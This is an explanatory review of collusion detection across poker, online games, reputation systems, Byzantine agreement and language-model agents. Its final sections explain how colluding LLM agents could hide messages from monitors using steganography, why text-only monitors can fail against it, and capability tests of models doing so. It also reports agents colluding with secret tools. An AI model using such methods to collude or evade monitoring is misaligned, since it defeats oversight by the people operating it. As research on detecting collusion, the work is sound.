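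- two accidental colluders, one of whom always played as if in league with whoever sat on the left, and the other with whoever sat on the right

The accidental colluders represented poor players whose mistakes happen to benefit another player. Each of the 364 possible trios of agents played a match of one million hands.

Winnings alone would have been a poor way to identify the colluders. Over all their matches, the strong colluders won about 36 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 32 for the strong honest player. The weak colluders lost about 12, compared with 15 for the weak honest player, and a losing record would not suggest successful cheating.

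The researchers scored all 91 pairs with two value functions. One used the strong honest agents' strategy, and the other used a strategy of intermediate quality.

| Score | Value function | Strong colluders | Weak colluders | Highest accidental pair | Fifth-ranked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Impact | Strong | 1st (100.6) | 2nd (38.6) | 3rd (37.5) | 9.2 |
| Total Impact | Intermediate | 1st (89.0) | 4th (30.6) | 2nd (36.6) | 13.3 |
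| Marginal Impact | Strong | 2nd (109.2) | 3rd (45.4) | 1st (119.6) | 5.4 |
| Marginal Impact | Intermediate | 2nd (110.7) | 3rd (41.7) | 1st (123.8) | 14.0 |

The same four pairs topped all four rankings, clearly ahead of the rest. Two of these pairs were colluding and two were accidental colluders, so an investigator who pursued all four would have investigated two innocent pairs. The scores have a margin of error of about 15, so Total Impact could not separate the weak colluders from the accidental ones. Marginal Impact ranked a pair of accidental colluders first.

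Mazrooei also tried three other scores. The Minimum Impact score is the smaller of the two members' contributions to the pair's joint winnings, on the theory that real collusion takes two willing partners. It ranked the colluding pairs first and third, but a pair of accidental colluders came second. The Mutual Impact score counts only what the two players do for each other, not what they do for themselves. It did badly, ranking the strong colluders ninth and the weak ones seventeenth.

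### The limits of the poker test

A detector that measures the benefit of collusion cannot find colluders who gain nothing from it. In another experiment, Mazrooei gave the weak agents so little information that they could only tell good cards from bad. The colluders among them lost 0.019 big blinds per hand when playing together, and none of the five scores identified them. Mazrooei compares them to beginners who try to collude and only hurt each other. A poker site may choose to ignore such players, but it could then miss a scheme that is still being perfected.

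The amount of data needed is a bigger problem. Mazrooei and colleagues repeated their analysis with only 100,000 hands from each match, and the strong colluders still came first on both scores. They point out that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. However, each pair of agents met in 12 matches, so every score was still based on 1.2 million shared hands. At 400,000 hands a year, two players would need three years at the same tables to produce that many. A ring that rotates its accounts could keep every pair well below 1.2 million.

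The test also favored the detector. The detector's value functions came from the same training algorithm as the players, and one of them used the honest agents' own strategy. Human players are less predictable, and the always-call experiment gives some idea of what happens when the value function does not match the play. The colluders worked together whenever they met and did not try to hide it. The researchers thought their method might also detect players who share their cards, but did not test this.

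The method is intended only for screening. A larger share of its alarms would be false on a real poker site than among the 14 agents, where two of the 91 pairs colluded. A site with 10,000 regular players has about 50 million possible pairs, and even if only a small fraction of them share a table, colluding pairs will be much rarer than two in 91.

### Correlated actions and designed games

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use a simpler signal than the value of each action. They measure the mutual information between two players' actions, which is the amount that one player's action reveals about the other's. For actions x and y with probabilities p, it is

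I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

In rock-paper-scissors, the mutual information between two players' choices is zero if they choose independently. If both choose each option a third of the time but always make the same choice, the mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Bonjour and colleagues report that this measure detects varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extend it to poker.

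Mutual information can be computed without a value function, but it is harder to use in poker. Honest players see the same public cards and respond to each other's bets, so their actions are related even without collusion. A detector would need a baseline for how much mutual information is normal. The measure also doesn't distinguish help from harm, since two rivals who react to each other's every move would score highly too.

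All these methods depend on colluders revealing themselves in ordinary play. In *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (2023), the investigator instead has the agents play a small set of specially designed games. Suppose each of two players can either keep $2 or give the other player $3. A player who cares only about personal winnings will keep the $2. Two partners who pool their winnings will both give, because together they end up with $6 instead of $4.

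The aim is to identify which players are colluding with each other across the whole population, using as few games as possible. *Deviate or Not* (2024) continues this line of work. An operator could use such tests more easily on software agents than on paying poker customers, who expect to play the game they signed up for. The tests also assume that colluders will help each other while being tested. Two colluders who recognised the test could both keep their $2, which would cost the pair $2 in total and make them look like strangers.

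### Accounts that keep meeting

Large action games have too many players and too many possible moves for a collusion table to be practical. Greige and colleagues therefore examined how pairs of accounts behave over several matches. The game they studied is a "battle royale", in which 20 teams of at least two players land on a map and fight until one team is left, while a shrinking safe area forces the survivors together. Players had posted videos of opponents who stood close to each other without fighting and joined forces against other teams to finish first and second.

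The game's designers had identified fewer than 100 colluders, which was not enough to train a program on known examples. Greige and colleagues instead looked for pairs that differed from the rest. For each pair of opponents, they recorded:

- the average distance between their landing places
- the average difference between their teams' final ranks
- whether they already knew each other, for example from having played on the same team
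- the number of matches in which they met
- the number of consecutive matches in which they met

One dataset covered 113,060 matches with 173,603 players over three days, and a second covered 44,097 matches with 128,342 players over two days, though the paper's abstract gives higher figures for the second. In the first dataset, teammates landed an average of 1,886 game units apart and opponents 31,433, so opponents who regularly land side by side are unusual.

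Close final ranks are harder to interpret. If 20 teams finish in random order, two given teams have a 4.7% chance of both reaching the top ten and finishing next to each other. The chance of this happening in exactly three of five matches is about 0.09%, which Greige and colleagues offer as evidence that such results are suspicious. But if 100,000 pairs each play five matches, about 94 of them will do so by chance. The true number will be higher, because the game matches players of similar skill and good teams often finish near each other. No single feature was enough to identify colluders, so the researchers combined all five.

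### Finding outliers with an Isolation Forest

An Isolation Forest is an algorithm that finds unusual cases without needing examples of them. It picks one feature at random, such as landing distance, and splits the pairs of players into two groups at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It then keeps splitting each group in the same way until every pair is alone. Unusual pairs take far fewer splits to isolate than pairs that resemble thousands of others. The algorithm repeats this process to build many trees, and the average number of splits determines each pair's anomaly score. Greige and colleagues used 100 trees, each built from a sample of 1,000.

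The program flagged 288 pairs in the first dataset and 56 in the second. The designers then checked the 20 most unusual pairs in each. They judged that 14 pairs in the first dataset were most likely colluding, and confirmed 16 in the second. The designers had already identified only a handful of colluders in the second dataset, and the program flagged all of them.

An Isolation Forest flags anything rare, whether or not it has to do with cheating, so some of the pairs it flags are errors. Two pairs near the top of the first list had met 18 times and knew each other, but they landed more than 18,000 units apart, and their final ranks differed by more than three places on average. The designers could not confirm that they were colluding, and they may have been friends who liked to play at the same time. In the second dataset, the program flagged some pairs whose final ranks were more than 14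 places apart, which is almost the opposite of what colluders want.

A success rate of 70% or 80% among the top 20 is good for a screening tool, but it applies only to the most extreme cases. Greige and colleagues do not report verdicts on the other 268 and 36 flagged pairs, where mistakes are probably more common. They also did not measure recall, because nobody knew how many colluders the data contained. The designers estimated about 500 a month for the whole game.

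The evaluation is also somewhat circular. When the designers decided whether a pair was guilty, they gave most weight to consecutive matches and close final ranks, and the program uses both of these as features. The program's agreement with the designers shows that it can reproduce their judgement, but is weaker evidence that their judgement was right.

Flagging suspicious pairs still saves reviewers time. Checking an obvious case of collusion by hand takes about three minutes, and less obvious cases take longer. At three minutes each, checking all 347,890 pairs of regular opponents in the first dataset would take more than 17,000 hours, while checking the 288 flagged pairs would take about 14. Greige and colleagues advise against automatic punishment and consider it better to miss some cheats than to ban an innocent player, who may have spent money on the account.

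A bot owner with enough accounts could evade this detector by repeatedly changing the pairs, because the program considered only pairs who had met at least five times in the first dataset or three times in the second. The owner could also have bots land far apart and meet later, since the program used only starting positions. The researchers planned to track the teams' positions throughout each match, which would make the second tactic harder.

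### Who spares whom

Laasonen and Smed tried to detect soft play from the record of a single game. They used the simulated game Pakuhaku, in which colluders gained an advantage by not shooting each other. They started with a hit matrix, a table showing how many times each player hit every other player. Colluders should hit each other unusually rarely.

The researchers turned the matrix into a network and treated players as close neighbours if they rarely hit each other. They then applied several clustering algorithms, which divide a network into groups. One, mutual nearest neighbour clustering, ranks each player's neighbours by closeness and groups players who are high on each other's lists. If A and B each hit the other less than they hit anyone else, they will probably end up in the same group. The researchers had to adjust an algorithm designed to find collusion among stock traders, because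 colluding traders deal with each other unusually often, while soft players rarely hit each other.

Laasonen and Smed also converted the hits into a simplified collusion table so they could use the scores from the poker research. Each hit counts as a loss for the target, and the shooter gets credit for the total number of hits. This avoids needing a value function, but it treats every hit as equally important, whether it stops the leader just before the finish or hits the player in last place.

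The tests covered 50 games in each setting. With two colluders who never shot each other, three of the four algorithms found the right group in most games. With three colluders, the stock-market algorithm failed, but mutual nearest neighbour clustering and a community detection algorithm worked well. Differences in the players' skill and strategy reduced accuracy slightly.

None of the algorithms could find colluders who sometimes shot each other. These colluders won no extra games, but they improved their ratio of hits scored to hits received, which could matter in a game that ranks players by that ratio.

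The experiment did not deal with false alarms. A clustering algorithm will usually divide players into groups whether or not anyone is colluding, and Laasonen and Smed left two problems for later work: how to decide whether there is a guilty group and how to choose it. The best algorithms also worked best with a setting one lower than the number of colluders, and an operator would not know that number. Because the method ignores skill, it may also mistake two poor players for colluders, since players who seldom hit anybody would have few hits between them.

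A longer record would help with some of these problems. Two players who don't shoot each other in one game may never have met on the map. If they don't shoot each other in 50 games but shoot everyone else at a normal rate, chance is an unlikely explanation. The operator would still have to rule out friends who are reluctant to shoot each other but have no joint plan to win.

### Tests on newer data

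More powerful algorithms do not necessarily solve the problem of missing labels. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) studies groups of accounts on pump.fun, a site for launching and trading cryptocurrency tokens, and tests how well programs predict which accounts would belong to a team in the second half of the study period. A simple method that averaged each account's features with those of its neighbours in the network scored 0.92. Two graph neural networks, which learn how to combine such information, scored 0.87 and 0.88 on the same measure. The simple method was considerably less accurate on teams it had not seen before, a difficulty an operator also faces whenever a new ring appears. The study had no confirmed list of team members, so its scores measure how well a program predicts suspicious behaviour rather than guilt.

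Language-model agents can leave traces like those of soft players. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that could adopt secret tools to help an ally. In Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players may challenge each other's claims, the colluders challenged less often once the tools became active, and their challenge rate stayed below that of agents without the tools until the experiment ended. An operator could see this in the game records without reading any messages, although a cautious honest player might also challenge rarely.

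In another game, Cleanup, the clearest sign of collusion was in the victims' behaviour. Players can remove pollution or "zap" each other. After the tools became active, the agents outside the alliance almost stopped doing either, which did not happen in games without the tools. A detector that scores only suspected colluders would miss this evidence.

Rose and colleagues tested a scheme from casino blackjack, in which one player keeps track of the cards already dealt and secretly tells a partner when the remaining cards are favourable. The partner, known as the Big Player, then bets more. In 20 games with collusion, the average correlation between the Big Player's bets and the card count was 0.42, while for everyone else it was close to zero. Individual games ranged from −0.88 to +0.95, and only 11 of the 20 had a correlation above 0.5. The researchers checked the other nine by hand and found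 that the agents were still trying to collude but carrying out the plan badly. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed all nine. It could also flag an innocent player, because someone who counts cards alone will bet in the same way.

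## Colluding agents in reputation and voting systems

Unlike a game operator, which has a record of every move, a site that ranks sellers or services usually knows about dealings only from customers' reports, so colluders can submit false ones. The site combines many reports into one score, for example by averaging ratings, as a committee combines its members' votes into one decision.

A vote or reputation score is reliable if the agents' reports are independent, so that errors tend to cancel out, or if no more than a known number of agents are dishonest. If five committee members are each independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If two of them secretly agree to vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when all three honest members are right, which happens 51% of the time.

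### False praise and false complaints

Suppose 20 honest customers have rated a service, and their ratings average 2 out of 5. Ten colluders each add a 5. The ratings now total 90 instead of 40, and the average rises to 90/30 = 3. In general, to raise the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, colluders need

k = n(τ − m) / (v − τ)

ratings of v, the highest score allowed, rounded up to a whole number. Here that is 20 × 1/2 = 10. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, use this formula to study ERC-8004, a public system launched in January 2026 in which anyone can rate AI agents that offer services.

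False complaints work the same way. Ten ratings of 1 would lower a competitor with 20 ratings from an average of 4 to 3. Near the top of the scale, complaints are far more effective than praise. With 20 existing ratings, it takes 20 ratings of 5 to raise an average from 4 to 4.5, but only four ratings of 1 to lower it from 4.5 to below 4.

ERC-8004 puts almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one reviewer could have the same effect as the ten colluders with a single rating of 23. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The specification warns against averaging ratings from all reviewers and expects users to select reviewers they trust, but leaves them to work out whom to trust.

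A median is much harder to manipulate. In the example with 30 ratings, the median is the midpoint between the 15th and 16th highest. With only ten colluders, both of those ratings come from honest customers. The colluders would need about as many ratings as the honest customers to set the median at will.

### One owner, many accounts

The ten colluders may all be Sybil accounts with the same owner. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that a large network cannot prevent this without a trusted authority to certify who is who. He imagined a computer that knows the others only through their messages. Two identities can prove to it that they are separate only by doing something that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

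- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ten participants.
- If the tests do not all take place at once, the attacker can use the same machine to pass them under any number of names.
- If the network admits anyone whom q members vouch for, an attacker with q accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes.
- If honest members do not coordinate the timing of their tests, even a weak attacker can collect vouchers for several names from different members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers per newcomer, it can obtain 100 identities.

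Douceur considered it unrealistic to expect a large network to meet the conditions that would prevent participants from holding multiple identities. Without those conditions, a system that can tolerate dishonesty in a third of its identities can tolerate it in only a much smaller share of its participants, about 3% if each dishonest participant has ten identities.

Some networks implicitly rely on an authority, for instance by treating each internet address as one participant. Douceur warned that a change in how addresses are allocated could undermine such a system.

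In ERC-8004, an agent's owner cannot rate it from the account that owns it but can do so from another account. Submitting a rating typically costs 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base, the other two blockchains in the study. To find Sybil accounts, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account first received money and grouped reviewers with a common source. This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Some of these reviewers may be innocent, since strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange could also share a source.

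Removing the flagged ratings left 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base with no ratings. For the other agents, the flagged ratings had typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues think the patterns fit automated rating of many agents better than independent reviews. There has been little money to steal so far. The median agent on Base had received only 70 cents in payments, though that is 259 times what a rating costs there.

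At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a completed task. Requiring a payment would help, but an owner who buys from their own service gets most of the money back. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore rates a service by following payments outward from businesses that a particular buyer already trusts. Payments among strangers count for little unless they connect to that network. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending, which made it about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method based on similarities between buyers.

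### How EigenTrust weighs opinions

Another approach gives more weight to reports from agents that are themselves trusted. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) developed this approach for file-sharing networks, where malicious peers (members' computers) supplied fake or damaged files.

Each peer i keeps a score sᵢⱼ for every peer j it has downloaded from, equal to the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. It converts these scores into shares:

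cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

A peer's shares always add up to 1, so it cannot give its friends unlimited praise. Negative scores count as zero, so a false complaint does no more damage than withholding praise. But a truthful complaint has no more effect either, and a peer with a bad record looks the same as a stranger.

The algorithm then calculates a global trust value for each peer. Let t be the list of all these values and C the table of shares. Each round computes

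t(new) = Cᵀ t(old),

which means that every peer divides its current trust among the others according to its shares. The rounds continue until the values settle.

Suppose four peers each start with a quarter of the trust. In each round, A gives all of its trust to B, and B gives 80% to A and 20% to C, which once sent it a good file. C and D collude by giving all of their trust to each other. Together they hold 55% of the trust after one round and 60% after two. Eventually they will have all of it, because B keeps giving trust to C, and neither C nor D gives any back.

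To prevent this, EigenTrust designates a few pre-trusted peers, such as computers belonging to the network's founders, and returns a fraction a of all trust to them in every round:

t(new) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(old) + a p,

where p divides the returned trust among the pre-trusted peers. If A is the only pre-trusted peer and a is 0.2, C and D end up with 26% instead of everything. If B had never trusted C, they would end up with nothing.

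### Attacks on EigenTrust

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks of roughly 50 to 60 ordinary honest peers, three pre-trusted peers and varying numbers of malicious ones. Peers were more likely to download files from more trusted peers.

| Strategy | What the malicious peers did | Result with EigenTrust |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Always sent bad files, and praised other bad suppliers they happened to meet | About 10% of downloads were bad |
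| Group | Always sent bad files, and praised each other from the start | About 10% were bad |
| Camouflage | Praised each other, but sometimes sent good files | Up to 28% were bad, when half their files were good |
| Spies | Some members sent only good files and gave all their trust to members that sent bad ones | About 5,000 bad downloads for every 500 good files supplied |

In a simulation where 40% of peers belonged to a malicious group, 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and 10% were bad with it. The 10% figure is close to the best possible result, because even honest peers sent bad files 5% of the time.

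Spies were the most efficient attackers. The camouflage strategy achieved only about 2,500 bad downloads for the same 500 good files. A spy's own record is perfect, so it keeps its reputation however many bad files its partners send. As in the farming groups of online games, members with clean records support those that do the damage. An investigator would have to look at which agents the spies rate highly, because the spies' own uploads are not suspicious.

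The method depends heavily on the pre-trusted peers. If one of them joins the coalition, it passes its guaranteed trust to the colluders. Kamvar and colleagues recommend having very few pre-trusted peers, but do not specify how a network should choose them.

Several peers calculate each trust value and settle disagreements by majority vote, so that no peer can report its own score. A coalition that makes up more than 40% of the network could influence these votes, but the simulations did not test this because they assumed the calculations were correct. One person could reach that share with thousands of Sybil accounts.

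Attackers can also exploit the allowance EigenTrust makes for newcomers. It picks a peer with no trust 10% of the time, because such peers could otherwise never earn any. An attacker can flood this pool with new identities and abandon each after it sends one bad file. Honest newcomers are then so outnumbered that hardly anyone picks them. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each new member read distorted text from an image, but AI models can now do this.

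A peer that sends a virus once in every hundred files keeps an excellent reputation under EigenTrust. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not address this attack, but they thought it mattered less in networks used mainly for music and films than in networks where people share programs.

### Agreement despite traitors

Some groups of computers have to agree on a decision without first building up reputations. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability to do this even when some members behave arbitrarily, whether they have broken down or are colluding with a perfect secret channel and a joint plan. The guarantee covers the worst they could do, so it does not depend on knowing their plan.

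The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, which must be the commander's if the commander is loyal.

Three generals, one of whom is a traitor, cannot be sure of agreeing on a plan if their messages are unsigned. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave contradictory orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 must attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who did hear "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

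A fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what the commander said, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two correct versions. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants all report honestly, so they have the same three versions and reach the same decision.

In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f faulty ones, so it needs seven members to withstand two and 100 to withstand 33. Three generals cannot withstand one traitor, so six cannot withstand two. If six could, three generals could withstand one traitor by each playing the parts of two. Pease, Shostak and Lamport published the bound in 1980 in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Before then, engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them.

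Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier because lieutenants can pass on the commander's signed order and a traitor cannot alter it. Lamport and colleagues showed that an order can then reach all loyal lieutenants consistently, however many traitors there are. A majority vote on the members' own reports still needs an honest majority, so a group with f dishonest members needs at least 2f + 1 in total.

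On the internet, however, signatures do not remove the need for 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones, because messages from honest computers can be late. Castro and Liskov (1999) explain why in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. In a group of n computers, f may never reply, so the system must be able to proceed after n − f replies. But the computers that have not replied may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the replies come from faulty computers. The remaining n − 2f honest replies must outnumber those f, so n must be greater than 3f.

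### Surviving a coalition and identifying it

A group can reach the right decision without learning who the traitors are. Suppose that, among four generals, Lieutenant 2 hears "attack" from the commander and Lieutenant 1 but "retreat" from Lieutenant 3. Lieutenant 2 correctly attacks but cannot tell whether Lieutenant 3 lied or the commander told Lieutenant 3 to retreat. With signatures, two contradictory orders from the same commander prove treachery, but colluders who consistently sign the same false report leave no such proof.

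Tolerating a coalition avoids accusing innocent agents, but it has a strict limit. The operator must choose f, the number of colluders the system can tolerate, in advance, and the colluders remain in the group. A group of seven can tolerate two colluders, so the guarantee fails if a third joins. Identifying and removing the first two would have prevented this. The guarantee also assumes that each account belongs to a separate party, so a system open to Sybil accounts may have passed its limit without anyone noticing.

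### Language-model agents as generals

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language-model agents could reach agreement just by talking. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of these starting numbers within 50 rounds. The game ended early if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

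Even without traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of 16. Warning Qwen3-14B that traitors might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none.

The researchers then added between one and four saboteurs to eight honest agents. The success rate fell further, mostly because groups ran out of time. They rarely settled on an invalid result. With four saboteurs, stopping the game takes eight of the 12 votes, so if all the saboteurs vote to continue, every honest agent must vote to stop.

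This is limited evidence about collusion because the saboteurs' instructions did not identify their fellow saboteurs or give them a private channel, and the saboteurs could not send different messages to different agents, as a treacherous commander does. Both models were also small by 2026 standards. The experiment does show that an operator cannot assume that a group of agents has the guarantees of a Byzantine algorithm. The operator could instead run the algorithm in ordinary software and use the agents only to supply votes.

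*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, a 2025 paper, reports results that look much more encouraging. Groups solving school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test kept their consensus with up to six malicious members, or 85.7% of the group. This does not disprove the one-third bound, which concerns what a group can guarantee against any attack. The task probably explains much of the difference, since an honest agent can check a calculation but cannot check another agent's claim about an arbitrary number.

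### When copies of one model fail together

Castro and Liskov allow an attacker to coordinate all the faulty computers, but they assume that computers become faulty independently. To make that assumption realistic, they recommend running the computers with different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators. Seven copies of one language model have much more in common. A group of seven can tolerate two faulty members. If each copy errs 10% of the time and the errors are independent, more than two will be wrong in 2.6% of cases, but if the copies always err together, all seven will be wrong in 10%.

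Real models make partly correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, across four datasets of rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.37 to 0.60 when they came from different models. Adding more voters cannot remove an error they share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows mathematically that when errors are correlated in this way, some risk of a wrong decision remains however large the committee becomes.

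Using a mixture of models has limited benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

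*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that different brand names are weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models. Choosing models for measured diversity works better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduced wrong majority answers on all ten tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. They also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100, because they more often failed to reach a majority.

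Shared errors can look like collusion in a record of votes, even when the agents have agreed to nothing. A monitor that flags agents for repeatedly voting together would flag honest copies of one model, and real colluders could blame their matching votes on their common training. One check is to put the same question to fresh copies that have had no contact with each other or with the suspects. If the fresh copies make the same mistake, the suspects' shared mistake is only weak evidence of a secret agreement.

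## Hidden messages between language-model agents

Agents usually have to communicate to carry out a joint plan. Language-model agents mostly write to each other in ordinary language, which their operator can read. Colluding agents therefore have a reason to use steganography, which hides a message inside content that looks ordinary. Encryption would work less well, because an unreadable message makes it obvious that the agents are hiding something.

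### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated hidden communication with a story about two accomplices in separate prison cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads each one and delivers only those that seem innocent, so they must hide the plan in letters about something else. The warden also hopes to trick one of them with a forged letter, so each needs a way to check that a letter really came from the other.

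Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* explains that Simmons was really concerned with nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report some facts, such as the number of missiles, but not others, such as their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might smuggle out forbidden information.

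The roles carry over to language-model agents as follows:

| In the prison | Among agents |
|---|---|
| The two prisoners | Colluding agents, for example one that holds confidential information and one that may not have it |
| The letters | Task messages, such as progress reports |
| The escape plan | The hidden message |
| The warden | The monitor |
| A code agreed before the arrest | A shared key, or habits of wording that both agents know |

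Anderson distinguishes passive wardens, who only read the letters, from active ones, who change them. American postal censors acted as active wardens during the Second World War by rephrasing telegrams in case the wording was a signal. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?"

The prisoners were accomplices before their arrest and could have agreed on a code. Agents that work for different companies may never have had any contact, although copies of the same model share everything they learned in training.

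### When secret collusion pays

Motwani and colleagues turned the prison into a formal model. Every possible group of agents has a channel, and a message on it reaches all members. The monitor can read every channel and decrypt anything the agents encrypt.

Each agent tries to maximise J = g + h, where g is its success at its main goal, such as profit, and h is how well it respects side conditions, such as not committing fraud. Let f stand for honest behaviour, f_c for open collusion and f_sc for secret collusion. Motwani and colleagues assume that

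g(f_sc) = g(f_c) > g(f) and h(f_sc) = h(f) > h(f_c).

Collusion raises profit, and only open collusion brings a penalty. Secret collusion therefore earns more than honesty, or J(f_sc) > J(f). The paper also concludes that honesty earns more than open collusion, but this holds only if the penalty is larger than the gain from colluding. If honest agents earn 100, collusion adds 10 and the penalty is 50, then secret collusion earns 110 and open collusion earns 60. With a penalty of 5, open collusion would earn 105, so agents would not need to hide it to earn more than honest agents.

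The model also assumes that the monitor never catches secret collusion. If the monitor catches it with probability q, the agents in this example expect to gain 10 − 50q, which is positive only when q is below 20%. A monitor that misses most hidden messages could therefore still deter the agents, if they weigh penalties this way.

Agents that have a reason to collude also need the ability to do so. They must agree on which hidden messages are possible, how the sender hides them and how the receiver recovers them. The more secure methods also need a key. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Agents that cannot discuss these choices may still converge on a Schelling point, an option so prominent that each expects the other to choose it.

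### What a monitor cannot learn from text

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an honest sender writes the text x, and P_S(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. The relative entropy

D = Σ P_C(x) ln [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

measures how far apart the two distributions are. If D is zero, they are identical and the method is perfectly secure. Suppose that an honest agent begins half its reports with "Hello" and half with "Good morning", in random order. If a colluder's greetings follow exactly the same pattern, nobody without the key can tell the two agents apart, even if the colluder's partner learns something from every greeting.

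If honest and colluding agents produce texts with the same distribution, a monitor that reads only the text is equally likely to flag either, however intelligent it is. Its recall therefore equals its false-alarm rate at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5.

Nearly perfect methods are more vulnerable to detection. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that a detector's recall can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most √(D/2), which is one percentage point if D is 0.0002. But D adds up over independent messages, so the limit rises to ten points after 100 messages and 100 points after 10,000, when it no longer constrains detection. Anderson likewise observed that the more text the warden has, the less the prisoners can safely hide in each part of it.

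Language models make perfect security more practical, because a program can calculate how likely a model is to write each next word. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* proves that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a way of linking hidden messages to texts that leaves the overall distribution of each unchanged. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

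- The sender and receiver share a private key. In the setting that *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) describes, they exchange it over a secure channel beforehand.
- The sender knows the distribution of ordinary text exactly.
- Ordinary text varies. If only one reply is acceptable, the sender has no choice in which to hide anything.
- The monitor is passive and sees only the text.

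Some weaker guarantees need no shared secret. Anderson showed that a public key is enough against a passive warden. Such methods assume that the monitor has limited computing power, as every real monitor does.

A monitor has difficulty estimating the distribution of ordinary text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that estimating it for a model's reasoning requires examples known to contain no hidden messages, but identifying such examples is the problem the monitor is trying to solve. Odd wording is poor evidence of a hidden message, since it may be a harmless by-product of training.

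One proposed test compares what different readers can do with a message. The monitor gives it to the suspected receiver and to a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. If the message raises the receiver's accuracy at some task from 50% to 90% but the sentinel's only from 50% to 60%, the "steganographic gap" is 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. The test can expose even perfectly secure steganography because it measures the receiver's decisions rather than the text. It requires a well-matched sentinel and a task on which the hidden information makes a difference. Later methods instead run statistical detectors on transcripts or examine the models' internal states.

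### Capability tests from GPT-4 to tool-using agents

For their 2024 paper, Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the separate skills that steganography requires. They also ran group tests in which a sender had to get a message to a receiver without an overseer noticing. GPT-4's results were mixed:

| Task | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|
| Choose the same simple scheme as a copy of itself | 56% |
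| Choose the same complex scheme | 16% |
| Choose the same scheme written as program code | 22% |
| Encode and decode text in Base64, a standard computer format | 92% |
| Encode and decode text with a simple letter-shift cipher | 54% |
| Coordinate through hidden messages without alerting the overseer | 26% |

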